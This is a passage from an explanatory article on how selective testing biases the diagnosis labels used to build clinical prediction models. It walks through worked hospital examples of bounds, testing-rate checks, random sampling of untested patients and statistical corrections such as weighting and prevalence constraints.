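For kidney disease, later diagnoses did not differ significantly by deprivation, and too few non-white participants lacked a record to compare ethnic groups directly. For diabetes, doctors recorded new cases faster in deprived participants after adjustment for factors such as age and recent testing. Doctors recorded new cases more slowly in non-white participants, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for HbA1c level.

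People in deprived areas may have more illnesses and so see doctors more often, which would give doctors more chances to notice anaemia, but Jeong and colleagues could not test this. They also could not tell whether the groups with more complete records were diagnosed earlier in the disease.

The studies also measure different things. The Florida study counted missed diagnoses in an emergency, the Boston data record test orders, and Duke's figures depend on which hospital patients return to. Black patients could get fewer tests at one hospital and still be more likely to return to it.

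How well a model works in a group may also not match how complete that group's records are. Diabetes records were almost as complete for non-white participants as for white ones, yet the model trained on them to detect unrecorded cases found only a third of those in non-white participants. For anaemia, the same kind of model found 55% of the unrecorded cases in non-white participants and only 18% in white ones.

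Developers therefore need to know the direction of the error for each disease and each hospital before they correct for it. If a developer assumed that records miss more cases in deprived patients and raised those patients' predicted risks to compensate, the anaemia model would get worse. Another team has used a hidden Markov model to correct for unequal testing and diagnosis of kidney disease in UK Biobank.

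## How can a hospital tell whether a model has this fault?

Jeong and colleagues could count missed diagnoses because UK Biobank took blood from everyone who joined. A hospital normally has results only for the patients its doctors chose to test. Its staff can look for warning signs in the records, compare doctors who test at different rates, and find out what later happened to untested patients, but all three checks depend on assumptions about the untested patients. Testing a random sample of them requires far fewer assumptions, but it costs more and raises questions of consent.

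### Why records alone cannot settle it

At hypothetical hospital A, 1,000 patients lack feature F. Doctors tested 150 of them and found 60 cases. In the original example, 40 of the 850 untested patients are also ill, so the true risk is 10%.

The records would be identical if 340 of them were ill, as at hospital E, where staff chose patients for testing at random. The true risk would then be 40%, the diagnosis would be missing at random, and the tested-only model would be correct.

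In any dataset of this kind, the records give the testing rate, P(T = 1 | X), and the risk among tested patients, P(Y = 1 | X, T = 1), but not the risk among untested patients, P(Y = 1 | X, T = 0). Any value of this last risk fits the records equally well. MAR holds if it equals the risk among tested patients with the same features, and fails otherwise. No statistical test of these records alone can therefore show whether a diagnosis is MNAR, however many patients they cover. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* similarly argues that observational data cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels.

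The records do set limits on the true risk:

P(Y = 1, T = 1 | X) ≤ P(Y = 1 | X) ≤ P(Y = 1, T = 1 | X) + P(T = 0 | X)

The lower limit assumes that no untested patient is ill, and the upper limit assumes that all of them are.

| Hospital A | With F | Without F |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases found | 90 | 60 |
| Untested | 100 | 850 |
| Lowest possible risk | 9% | 6% |
| Highest possible risk | 19% | 91% |

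The distance between the limits is the share of patients who went untested, so more records of the same kind would not narrow it. The limits rule out a model that gives patients with F an average risk of 30%, but not the tested-only model (10% with F and 40% without) or the model that counts untested patients as negative (9% and 6%). The ranges for the two groups also overlap, so they do not show which group is at higher risk.

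*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that many existing methods for selectively recorded outcomes assume that the data include every reason why some outcomes were recorded and others weren't.

### Tables of testing rates

The cheapest check is to count what share of patients got the test at each site, under each clinician, in each patient group and at each level of predicted risk. At hospital A, the table would look like this:

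| | With F | Without F |
|---|---|---|
| Testing rate | 90% | 15% |
| Positive results among the tested | 10% | 40% |
| Risk predicted by the tested-only model | 10% | 40% |
| Risk predicted by the untested-as-negative model | 9% | 6% |

One warning sign is that doctors seldom test the patients the tested-only model rates at highest risk. Either the doctors are missing hundreds of cases or the model is wrong about most of these patients. The table does not show which, but staff can use it to choose which patients to investigate.

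Another warning sign is a group of patients who are almost never tested, because the model has to extrapolate to them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some people are so easy for experts to judge that they never appear in the labelled data.

Large differences in testing rates can have innocent causes. Chang and colleagues' work shows that a hospital with sicker patients should test more of them, so comparisons should be between patients with similar features. Small samples also produce differences by chance. If every doctor had the same underlying testing rate of 15%, the observed rate for a doctor who saw 50 patients could easily be anywhere from 5% to 25%. Some patients who seem untested may also have had the test at another hospital.

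Equal testing rates are not proof of safety either. Two doctors who each test 15% of their patients may choose them very differently.

### Does the score predict who gets tested?

Staff can also calculate how well the model's score predicts T, whether the patient was tested. At hospital A, the model that counts untested patients as negative has an AUROC of 0.55 for the recorded diagnosis but 0.88 for T. A model that predicts testing so much better than the diagnosis may have learned mainly which patients get tested.

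However, a good model should also predict testing to some extent, because doctors try to test the patients at highest risk. In the earlier chest pain example, the department tested four in five older patients and one in five younger ones. A model that gave each age group its correct risk would have an AUROC of 0.80 for testing. The AUROC would be the same whether the department chose patients within each age group at random (MAR) or because they looked ill (MNAR), since the testing rates are the same.

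A low AUROC is not conclusive either. In *smdi*, Weberpals, Raman and colleagues (2024) describe software that runs a similar check on missing features. It trains a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict which patients lack a value. In the researchers' synthetic data on cancer patients, the AUROC was 0.63 for a feature missing at random, 0.51 for one missing completely at random and 0.52 for one missing not at random. A result near 0.5 may therefore mean that the gaps are harmless, or that they depend on something nobody recorded.

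If a model updates its predictions during a hospital stay, staff can also exclude the predictions made after doctors' orders and measure how far accuracy falls, as Kamran and colleagues did for sepsis.

### Doctors who test at different rates

Comparing doctors can reveal more, as long as it is largely random which doctor a patient sees. Suppose two teams at hospital A each see 500 patients without F, and patients go to whichever team is on duty.

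| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without F | 500 | 500 |
| Tested | 50 | 100 |
| Positive results | 25 | 35 |
| Share of tests that were positive | 50% | 35% |

If testing within each team did not depend on who was ill, both shares would equal the true risk, apart from chance, so a clear difference between them is evidence against MAR. Here the difference could be due to chance because there were only 150 tests, so the hospital would need to collect more data.

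The comparison also narrows the range of the true risk. Team 2 found disease in 7% of its patients and left 80% untested, so the risk for patients without F must be between 7% and 87%. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proves that the best lower limit comes from the most lenient decision-maker, here the team that tests the most. The proof assumes that, among people with the same recorded features, the choice of decision-maker is unrelated to their outcomes or to any unrecorded factors.

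A range of 7% to 87% is too wide to be useful, but a further assumption narrows it. Team 2 did 50 more tests than Team 1 and found 10 more cases, so one in five of the extra tests was positive. Suppose Team 2 tests everyone Team 1 would have tested, then moves on to the next most worrying patients. The 400 patients it leaves untested should be no more likely to be ill than those extra 50. At most 80 of them would then be ill, so the true risk would be at most 23%, which would rule out the tested-only model's prediction of 40%.

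The extra assumption may be wrong. If both teams overlook the same unusual form of the disease, the patients whom nobody tests could be at high risk. Team 1 may also have a higher share of positive tests because its doctors are better at recognising illness, or because it works at night and sees sicker patients. The hospital should therefore check that the teams' patients are alike, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer did for shifts. Comparisons between hospitals are weaker, because patients are not assigned to hospitals at random. A hospital with more positive tests may serve an area where the disease is more common.

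### Comparing a model with doctors by contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses these differences in another way. Its method, contraction, compares a model's decisions with people's without guessing any missing outcomes. In a court, it starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge. The researchers use a model to choose which of them to detain, until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. They then compare how often the remaining defendants offended or failed to appear with how often those released by the stricter judge did.

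A hospital could apply the same idea to testing:

1. Take the patients tested by the team that tests the most, which is Team 2.
2. Rank these patients by the model's score.
3. Remove the patients with the lowest scores until the number of tests matches Team 1's. At hospital A, this leaves 50 of Team 2's 100 tests.
4. Count the positive results among those 50 and compare the total with the 25 that Team 1 found.

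Team 2 tested every patient in this comparison, so they all have a result. Hospital A's models give all patients without F the same score, so using the models to choose 50 of the 100 would mean choosing at random. On average, this would find 17 or 18 of the 35 positive results. Team 1's doctors found 25 with the same number of tests, so they are better than the models at choosing among these patients.

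Lakkaraju and colleagues tried contraction on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. Contraction works even when doctors act on information missing from the records, but it still requires the two teams to see similar patients. It cannot assess testing rates above Team 2's, so it gives no information about the 400 patients whom Team 2 left untested. Because it uses only the ranking of patients, a model could do well even if all its predicted risks were four times too high.

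### What happened to the untested patients

Another check in Weberpals and colleagues' software can separate MAR from MNAR for a missing feature by comparing the outcomes of patients who have no recorded value for it with those of similar patients who do. The check doesn't work when the outcome itself is missing, so a hospital needs a substitute outcome, such as a return visit or a death soon after the patient goes home.

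Suppose half of hospital A's missed cases come back within a month. If 40 of the 850 untested patients without F are ill, 20 (2.4% of the 850) will return. If 340 are ill, 170 (20%) will return. Even rough follow-up could distinguish the two. But 20 patients would also return if there were 340 missed cases and only 6% of them came back. The hospital therefore needs a reasonable estimate of how often missed cases return, which is easier to get for heart attacks than for a disease that takes years to cause symptoms.

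A bad result is a high rate of later events among untested patients, especially those with high scores. As in the studies of heart attack and stroke, some of these events will have other causes, and some missed cases will lead to no recorded event. The rate is also hard to compare with that of tested patients, because those who tested positive usually got treatment.

Experts can also review patients' records and estimate the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for 2,497 patients treated after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors had withdrawn or limited life support, or another event such as organ failure had cut recovery short. Nobody could know whether these patients would otherwise have woken. Three to five experts read a summary of each case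 and estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive.

In Shen and colleagues' study, models with similar AUROCs for patients with known outcomes gave substantially different predictions for patients with unknown outcomes. An evaluation restricted to known outcomes would have missed this. Shen and colleagues treat the experts' estimates as opinions rather than true outcomes, and the experts saw only written summaries. When a hospital reviews untested patients in this way, disagreement between the experts and the model is a reason to investigate, but either could be wrong. Unlike the unknown outcomes in this study, an untested patient's disease status can usually be determined if the hospital runs the test in time.

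### Testing a random sample of the untested

The most direct check is to choose some untested patients at random and test them. At hospital A, a computer could pick 200 of the 850 patients without F whom doctors had decided not to test. If 40 of the 850 are ill, the sample should contain about 9 of them. The hospital would then estimate that doctors had missed 9/200 × 850 cases, or about 38. Adding the 60 cases that doctors found gives 98 in 1,000 patients, a prevalence of about 10%.

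The tested-only model predicts a 40% risk for these patients, which would mean about 80 cases in the sample. Nobody could mistake 9 for 80. Even 20 random tests would probably reveal an error this large, since they should find about 8 cases if the model is right but only 1 if the true risk is 10%. More tests are needed to estimate the risk precisely. The 95% margin of error is approximately:

1.96 × (850 / 1,000) × √(p(1 − p) / m)

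Here p is the share of untested patients who are ill (4.7%) and m is the number sampled. With 200 tests, the margin is about 2.5 percentage points either way. If the hospital wants to know only about these 850 patients, the margin shrinks to 2.2 points, because the sample includes almost a quarter of them.

| Untested patients sampled | Expected cases | Margin for these 850 patients | Margin if they represent a much larger group |
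|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | ±4.8 points | ±5.0 points |
| 100 | 5 | ±3.3 points | ±3.5 points |
| 200 | 9 | ±2.2 points | ±2.5 points |
| 400 | 19 | ±1.3 points | ±1.8 points |

The hospital can then re-evaluate the model by giving each of the 200 patients a weight of 4.25 (850/200), so that they represent all 850. If it also samples the untested patients with F, it can estimate calibration and the AUROC for everyone who arrived. At hospital A, the tested-only model's AUROC would fall from 0.65 to about 0.50. Corbin and colleagues used the same kind of weighting for their withheld alerts.

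The hospital has to select patients after their doctors have decided not to test them but while the disease is still detectable. If doctors know in advance that a patient will be in the sample, they may change their decision. The fault will also return if staff replace some patients on the computer's list with others who look more ill.

Errors in the test itself can also produce a surprising result. If the test wrongly gave a positive result for 2% of healthy people, the sample would include about 4 false positives along with the 9 true cases, and the estimated prevalence would rise from 10% to about 11.5%. False positives matter more when few of the sampled patients are ill.

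### A sampling method tried on cancer records

*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar sampling method for algorithms that search medical records for an outcome. Reviewers read the full record of every patient the algorithm labels positive, plus a random sample of those it labels negative. The researchers then weight each sampled negative patient by the total number of negatives divided by the number sampled. Because the researchers choose the sample themselves, they know every patient's chance of being in it and do not have to assume MAR.

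To decide how many records to review, researchers first use the algorithm's predicted risks to guess how many cases were missed. They then choose the smallest sample that should give a narrow enough margin of error. They can start with a random pilot sample and, if the missed cases seem concentrated at certain levels of predicted risk, take more of the remaining sample from those levels.

Tang and colleagues tested the method in 162 simulated scenarios with 3,000 patients each. Treating the reviewed patients as representative of everyone overstated sensitivity by 12.9 percentage points on average and understated specificity by 38.1 points. With the correct weights, the average error was about half a point for sensitivity and almost zero for specificity. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time. In a further test, the researchers made ill patients slightly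 more likely than healthy ones with similar predicted risks to enter the second part of the sample. This biased the sensitivity estimates and made the confidence intervals less reliable.

They also applied the method to an algorithm that detects whether breast cancer has come back. Reviewers had read the records of all 3,336 patients at Duke, so the researchers could compare estimates from repeated samples with the true figures.

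| Recurrence within | Patients with a known outcome | Negative records sampled | True sensitivity | Average estimate | Range of 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2,503 | 125 | 63.0% | 65.5% | 45% to 87% |
| 4 years | 2,051 | 150 | 64.7% | 65.7% | 49% to 94% |
| 5 years | 1,649 | 175 | 67.9% | 69.4% | 56% to 85% |

The estimates were close to the truth on average, but a hospital that drew only one sample could get a figure far from it. At three years, the algorithm had missed about 40 recurrences among the nearly 2,400 patients it classified as negative, so a sample of 125 of them would contain only about two missed recurrences. Using the pilot to decide where to sample more heavily did not consistently help. Tang and colleagues calculate that even the best allocation would have brought only modest gains.

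This study supports the sampling method, but its reviewers did not test anyone. They looked for recurrences that doctors had documented and the algorithm had missed. Reading records cannot find a disease if nobody tested for it and the notes contain no sign of it.

### Rare diseases, cost and consent

Random testing is least informative when the disease is rare. Tang and colleagues give a formula for the largest number of missed cases that is still plausible when the sample contains none. If hospital A tested 200 of its 850 untested patients without F and found no cases, up to 13 of the 850 could still be ill, which is a useful limit. But suppose a hospital has 10,000 untested patients, and its doctors have found 20 cases of a rare disease. If 200 random tests find no more, there could still be about 180 missed cases, so the doctors may have found every case or only one in ten.

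Sampling more patients with high scores can help if the score identifies missed cases well, but the score may not do so if the model is faulty. Several hospitals could also pool their samples if they only need a result for the whole group. The records review at Duke suggests that hospitals should not expect targeted sampling to make up for a small sample.

Whether random testing is practical depends on the test. At hospital A, 200 extra tests would add 19% to the 1,050 it already does. This may be affordable for a blood test, particularly if the laboratory can use blood left over from another test. But doctors could not reasonably perform cardiac catheterisation on randomly chosen people whom they believe to be healthy. For a risky or invasive test, a hospital may have to rely on follow-up and comparisons between doctors. It might also randomise only patients whom doctors are unsure whether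 to test, though the results would then apply only to such patients.

A test that no doctor considered necessary is for research rather than care, so the hospital would normally need ethical approval, and the patient's consent unless an ethics committee waived it. D'Amour observes that high stakes make careful evaluation of these systems both essential and more complicated. A positive result may help a patient whose disease doctors missed, but a false positive may lead to harmful treatment. The hospital has to decide before testing who will receive the results and act on them.

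Refusals can also reintroduce selection. Suppose 150 of the 200 patients chosen at hospital A agree to be tested, and 7 test positive. If none of the 50 who refused is ill, the estimated prevalence without F is 9%. If all 50 are ill, it is 30%. Before allowing for chance, this range still excludes the model's prediction of 40%, but it is much wider than the margin from sampling. A study with many refusals could provide little more information than the original records.

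### What the guidelines cover

Hospitals can use published guidelines to question a model before they spend money on tests. In the TRIPOD+AI reporting checklist, Collins and colleagues tell researchers to define the outcome, explain how and when they assessed it, and state whether the method was consistent across sociodemographic groups. Researchers should also report how much data is missing, how they handled it and why they left any data out.

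No item on the checklist specifically requires a study to report the share of patients who got the test that determines the outcome. A study that includes only tested patients should reveal this share when it reports the patients it excluded. A study that counts untested patients as negative can report that no outcomes are missing, because every patient has a label. The checklist is also a guide to reporting, and Collins and colleagues say it is not a tool for judging quality.

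Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, provide such a tool, with 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Several apply to hospital A:

- **Did the inclusions and exclusions produce a representative dataset?** A tested-only analysis does not, because it leaves out 950 of the 2,000 patients.
- **Did researchers define and assess outcomes in a similar way for all participants?** They did not if they counted untested patients as negative. A test result determined some labels and the absence of a test determined the others.
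- **Did researchers assess outcomes without using or knowing the predictor data?** The laboratory may not know whether a patient has F, but the decision to test depended on it.
- **Did researchers handle participants with missing data appropriately?** Neither simply dropping untested patients nor calling them healthy is appropriate here.

An assessor could still answer the question about similar outcomes too generously. A study may apply one definition to everyone, such as a troponin result above a certain level, even though doctors chose whom to test. Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, used the original version of PROBAST to assess 152 machine learning models. They judged that 118 (78%) had an outcome defined and determined in a similar way for all participants. But they describe this as using the same categories or thresholds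 for everyone, which is possible even if most patients never had the test. The share of models with no hidden differences in testing could be much lower.

Andaur Navarro and colleagues judged that the researchers had handled missing data appropriately for 20 models (13%) and inappropriately for 62 (41%). For the other 70, the publications did not give enough information to tell.

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that dataset documentation highlight labels at high risk of bias, including those that depend on individuals' discretion. It gives a heart attack diagnosis based on troponin as an example of a label from an instrument, and warns that labels of every type can be biased. A hospital buying a model would benefit most if the documentation also gave the testing rate for each main patient group and doctors' reasons for ordering the test.

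### Why local validation can choose the wrong model

A hospital that validates models using its own patients' routine test results can reject a correct model and keep a faulty one. Suppose hospital A compares its faulty tested-only model with one that correctly predicts a 10% risk for everybody. Among the hospital's tested patients, the faulty model has an AUROC of 0.65 and perfect calibration. The correct model has an AUROC of 0.50 and seems to underestimate the risk for patients without F by a factor of four.

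Adjusting the correct model to fit local results would make this worse by raising the predicted risk for patients without F from 10% to 40%. The random sample of 200 would reverse the comparison because, after weighting, about 10% of patients without F would have the disease, as the correct model predicted.

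## Which corrections exist, and what must be true for each to work?

Testing a random sample of untested patients gives a hospital the missing outcomes for those patients. Developers who cannot do this have to rely on assumptions, and the available corrections differ mainly in what they assume. Some assume that the recorded features explain who got the test. Others add a fact from outside the hospital, such as how common the disease is, or model how doctors choose whom to test. A few use partial information, such as positive results alone, a limited number of new tests or experts' opinions.

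### If the recorded features explain who got the test

Inverse probability weighting gives each tested patient a weight of 1 / P(T = 1 | X), so a tested patient counts for more if doctors seldom test similar patients. In the chest pain example, the department that drew lots tested 80% of older patients and 20% of younger ones. Each tested older patient counts as 1.25 patients, and each tested younger one as 5. The 80 heart attacks found in older patients become 100, and the 4 found in younger patients become 20. The total of 120 is 12% of the 1,000 patients, which is the true rate.

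When the same department chose patients for testing by how ill they looked, its testing rates stayed the same, and so did the weights. Weighting raises the 95 heart attacks in older patients to 119 and the 16 in younger patients to 80, which gives an estimated rate of 20%.

Weighting can make an evaluation less accurate. The tested-only model has an AUROC of 0.65 among hospital A's tested patients, but its true AUROC is 0.50. Weighting raises the estimate to 0.70, because the 150 tested patients without F, who were unusually ill, then represent all 1,000 patients without F.

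Weights also become unstable when testing is rare. If doctors test only one in 200 patients of a certain kind, each tested patient counts as 200 people, and one unexpected result can change the estimate substantially. Weighting can't represent a kind of patient that doctors never test, because there are no results to weight.

The Begg-Greenes correction, an early remedy for verification bias, fills in the missing diagnoses. It assumes that, among patients with the same result on the test under study, the disease is equally common in those who had the reference test and those who did not. Arifin and Yusof apply it to 2,688 patients who had a heart scan.

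| Heart scan | Disease found | No disease found | No angiography | All patients | Estimated number with disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 195 | 232 | 996 | 1,423 | 195/427 × 1,423 = 650 |
| Negative | 5 | 39 | 1,221 | 1,265 | 5/44 × 1,265 = 144 |

The scan was positive for 650 of the estimated 794 people with disease, so its sensitivity falls from 97.5% to 81.9%. Its specificity rises from 14.4% to 59.2%.

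The new sensitivity depends heavily on the five people who had disease despite a negative scan. If angiography had found four, the estimate would be 85%, and if it had found six, 79%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 93%. Arifin and Yusof also tried multiple imputation, which fills in each missing diagnosis many times according to the predicted risk and averages the results. It gave a sensitivity of 80.3%. The two methods agree because both assume MAR, so their agreement is not evidence that MAR holds.

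### Judging a model before it reaches a new hospital

Ulichney and Coston address a common practical problem. A hospital wants to know how well a finished model will perform on its patients, but it has no outcomes for them yet. The only outcomes come from another hospital, which tested some of its patients. Their estimator requires four assumptions:

1. At the original hospital, the missing outcomes are MAR.
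2. Patients with the same features have the same risk at both hospitals, so the hospitals differ only by covariate shift.
3. Every kind of patient at the original hospital had some chance of getting the test.
4. No kind of patient is vastly more common at the new hospital than at the original one.

Let L be the model's error for one patient, such as the gap between the predicted risk and the outcome. Let μ(X) be the average error among tested patients with features X at the original hospital. Under the four assumptions:

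average error at the new hospital = average of μ(X) over the new hospital's patients

In other words, the evaluator learns from tested patients how wrong the model is for each kind of patient, then averages these errors using the new hospital's mix. Because μ(X) is itself an estimate, Ulichney and Coston add a correction. For N patients at the new hospital:

estimate = (1/N) × [sum of μ(X) over the new patients + sum of w(X) × (L − μ(X)) over the tested patients]

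The weight w(X) is the number of patients with features X at the new hospital divided by the number of tested patients with those features at the original hospital.

Suppose the original hospital tested 400 older and 100 younger patients, and the new one has 200 older and 800 younger patients. The model's average error is 0.3 for older patients and 0.1 for younger ones. A plain average over the tested patients is 0.26, but the correct figure for the new hospital is 0.14. If the evaluator wrongly estimates the younger patients' average error, μ, as 0.15, the first sum alone gives 0.18. Each tested younger patient has a weight of 8, so the second sum subtracts 100 × 8 × 0.05, or 40. Dividing by the 1,000 new patients gives 0.04, which lowers the estimate to 0.14. In large samples, the estimate is correct if either the weights or the estimated errors are correct.

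Ulichney and Coston tried the estimator on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 US intensive care admissions. They trained a model at one hospital and evaluated it for three others whose patients differed in age or ethnicity. They simulated the outcomes and the testing so that they would know the right answer. In the simulation, older patients had a higher risk but were less likely to have a label. The estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals, but its advantage was smaller when they also counted random error. At two hospitals a simpler method did about as well, and at the third the results were too uncertain to rank the methods.

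They then used real laboratory results, such as BNP, a blood marker of heart strain. At two hospitals, their estimate of the model's error for BNP was well above that of a method that corrected for missing labels but not for the different patients, and nobody knows which estimate is closer to the true error.

In further simulations, an unrecorded factor influenced both testing and the outcome. Every method became more biased as this influence grew. Ulichney and Coston's estimator and a simple combination of weights performed best when the influence was mild to moderate, but all the methods performed badly when it was strong. The second sum in the formula cannot correct this error, because μ and w both depend only on recorded features. The estimator also only evaluates a model, so a hospital that gets a bad result needs another method to train a better one.

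### Adding facts from outside the hospital

If a hospital knows how common the disease is among all its patients, it can narrow the range of possible risks without assuming MAR. Suppose a reliable study shows that 10% of hospital A's 2,000 patients are ill, which is 200 cases. The doctors found 150, so the other 50 are among the untested patients. If all 50 have F, the risk is 14% with F and 6% without it. If none of them have F, the risk is 9% with F and 11% without it.

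| What the hospital knows | Possible risk with F | Possible risk without F |
|---|---|---|
| Its own records | 9–19% | 6–91% |
| Its own records and a prevalence of 10% | 9–14% | 6–11% |

The tested-only model's prediction of 40% for patients without F is now impossible. The untested-as-negative model (9% and 6%) is also wrong, since its predictions add up to 150 cases instead of 200. The ranges still overlap, so the hospital cannot tell whether F matters.

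This works only if the prevalence is right. If the hospital wrongly believed that 15% of its patients were ill, it would calculate that 150 cases were missing. At most 100 of them could have F, because only 100 patients with F went untested. The calculated range for the risk among patients without F would then be 11% to 21%, which excludes the true risk of 10%. Prevalence figures for the general population are easy to find, but they may differ greatly from the rate among people who come to an emergency department.

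Balachandar and colleagues build a known prevalence into a full prediction model. Z stands for whatever the doctor sees that the record lacks, and s is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability:

r = Xβ + Z

P(Y = 1) = s(r)

P(T = 1) = s(αr + Xδ)

The score r measures the patient's risk. α measures how strongly testing depends on that risk, and δ describes how features affect testing other than through risk, for example through a screening policy based on age. The prevalence constraint fixes the average of Y. A second constraint, the expertise constraint, sets δ to zero for some features. For example, it may be reasonable to assume that a woman's height affects whether she gets a mammogram only through her risk of cancer.

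Without these constraints, the model must rely largely on the assumed shapes of its equations to separate risk from testing habits. Balachandar and colleagues prove that fixing one unknown at a plausible value does not, on average, make the estimates of the others less precise. In 200 simulated datasets, the constraints generally made the estimates more precise and more accurate. But a false constraint can make a wrong answer more precise. For example, hospital A has a rule that makes it test nursing home residents at a very high rate. A model that assumed living in a nursing home affects testing only through risk would wrongly attribute that rate to higher risk among residents.

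For the UK Biobank data on younger women, the researchers set the prevalence of breast cancer at 2% over ten years. In that time, 51% of the women had a mammogram, and 3% of those had a cancer diagnosis. These figures imply a risk of about 1% among the women who had no mammogram. The researchers let ethnicity, deprivation, genetic risk and age affect testing directly, but not height, a previous biopsy or age at first period. The assumption about biopsies is debatable, since doctors may monitor women who have had one more closely.

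Among women with a mammogram, 6.0% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk had cancer, compared with 1.8% of the lowest fifth. Some women without a mammogram attended a later visit, so the researchers could check the predictions for them too. Among them, cancer had appeared in 4.1% of the highest fifth and 1.6% of the lowest. The AUROC was 0.63 in both groups, about the same as for established breast cancer models.

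This is better evidence than most corrections have, because it covers people who were originally untested. But women who return for a later visit may differ from those who do not, and some of their cancers probably began after the ten years ended. The check also tests only ranking, so it does not confirm the 1% risk that follows from the chosen prevalence.

Without the prevalence constraint, the estimated risk of cancer rose with age and then fell, although earlier research shows that it keeps rising. The UK invites women for routine screening from the age of 50, so those who have a mammogram much earlier are unusual, and the unconstrained model applied the age pattern among them to all women.

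Outside data can also supply weights, as Learoyd and colleagues showed for COVID-19 patients in south London. Among adults who did not die, the national chance of going into hospital with COVID-19 was 0.126% for white people and 0.238% for Black people, so each surviving white patient counted as about 794 people and each surviving Black patient as about 420. They assumed a 90% chance of going into hospital for people who died, which gives a weight of 1.1. These weights depend on the outcome, so the method does not require MAR.

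Before weighting, the rate of death among Black patients appeared to be 0.63 times that among white patients. After weighting, it was 1.06 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 2.00, so the corrected result is compatible with anything from about half to twice the rate among white patients. The estimated rates for minority patients rose when the researchers assumed that people from ethnic minorities who died were less likely than white people to have reached hospital. They had no figures to support this assumption and relied on news reports that some groups were reluctant to go to hospital.

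### Trying different strengths of selection

Another approach is to model how testing depends on the disease. *Accounting for misclassification bias of binary outcomes due to underscreening* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) uses one equation for the risk of disease and another for the chance of a test. The testing equation includes a number, λ, for how much more likely ill patients are to get the test than healthy patients with the same features. If λ is zero, diagnoses are missing at random. Because λ can't be estimated from the data, the researchers repeat the analysis with a range of values.

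The model implies a simple rule for patients with the same features:

odds of disease among the untested = odds among the tested / e^λ

Here e^λ is the odds that an ill patient gets the test divided by the odds that a healthy patient does. Among hospital A's patients without F, 150 were tested, and their odds of disease are 60 to 90. The estimated risk for all 1,000 depends on e^λ.

| e^λ | Ill among the 850 untested | Risk without F |
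|---|---|---|
| 1 (MAR) | 340 | 40% |
| 2 | 213 | 27% |
| 5 | 100 | 16% |
| 13.5 (the true value) | 40 | 10% |
| No limit | 0 | 6% |

Analysing only tested patients and labelling untested patients as negative are at opposite ends of this table. To rule out the top rows, a hospital would need outside evidence that its doctors are at least moderately good at spotting illness.

Zhang and colleagues applied their model to 14,007 children who came to a Cincinnati emergency department with an asthma attack. Doctors ordered a chest X-ray for 4,708 of them, and it showed pneumonia in 280. The researchers report that an estimated 5.6% of all the children had pneumonia when λ was 0, and 3.2% when λ was 4. The second figure looks too high, because applying the rule above to the published counts gives about 2.1%, close to the 2.0% that comes from treating every child without an X-ray as free of pneumonia.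 The paper is also inconsistent about sex, reporting a higher risk for boys in one place and for girls in another.

In simulations, the method estimated the effects of two features with an error of about 1% or less. Counting untested patients as negative produced errors of up to 86%, and analyzing only tested patients produced errors of up to 11%. However, the researchers gave the method the true value of λ, which a hospital would not know.

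Some methods try to estimate from the data how missingness depends on the diagnosis itself. Arifin and Yusof applied one to the heart scans, using expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing the missing diagnoses and refitting the model to those guesses. They estimated the scan's sensitivity at 71.2% and its specificity at 64.4%. These figures imply that 49% of all patients had disease, compared with 30% under the Begg-Greenes correction. They also imply that half of the patients who did not have angiography had disease, but only 42% of those who did. That would mean doctors tended to send the healthier patients for an invasive test, which is hard to believe. A method that allows for MNAR can therefore give a less plausible answer than one that assumes MAR.

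### Combining guesses with a model of testing

Chang and Wiens use expectation-maximisation to train a prediction model on records that count untested patients as negative. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model of disease on tested patients only.
2. Train a second model to predict each patient's chance of getting the test, from the features and from the patient's group, such as race.
3. Keep the real results of tested patients, and give each untested patient the predicted risk as a temporary label.
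4. Retrain the disease model on these labels, with a penalty that lowers the risk of untested patients, especially those who had a high chance of being tested. Repeat the last two steps until the predictions settle.

The penalty is meant to offset the advantage that often-tested groups have in the recorded labels. If a patient had no chance of being tested, the penalty disappears and the prediction is entirely extrapolated. The method still assumes MAR. Its training formula also counts positive results twice, so the predicted risks may need adjusting even if they rank patients well.

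In one set of simulations, doctors tested a quarter of patients, and the group with half the disease rate was twice as likely to be tested. The new method had a median AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model that counted untested patients as negative and 0.815 for a model that used only tested patients. The tested-only model was better in a typical case, but its AUROC fell to 0.623 in the worst case, while the new method's never fell below 0.768. The new method also had the smallest median difference in accuracy between the two groups.

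Chang and Wiens then used real records of 5,301 intensive care patients, about 90% of whom had a blood culture. They treated the recorded sepsis labels as the truth and hid some using simulated testing rules based on a common sepsis score. In the setting they highlight, their model's median AUROC was 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the labels. Because they wrote the testing rules themselves, the experiment could not show what happens when doctors decide whom to test based on signs that nobody recorded.

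### A chain of emergency decisions

Patients often pass through several decisions before anyone learns the outcome. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies emergency patients whose doctors may send them home or admit them to hospital or intensive care. The outcome, death in hospital, is missing for patients sent home.

The model predicts each patient's risk from the recorded features, then assumes that the doctor's estimate varies around that prediction because the doctor sees things the record lacks. If the doctor's estimate exceeds one threshold, the doctor admits the patient to hospital, and if it exceeds a higher one, to intensive care. When a patient with a low predicted risk goes straight to intensive care, the doctor must have judged the risk to be high, so the decision provides information about the patient's risk.

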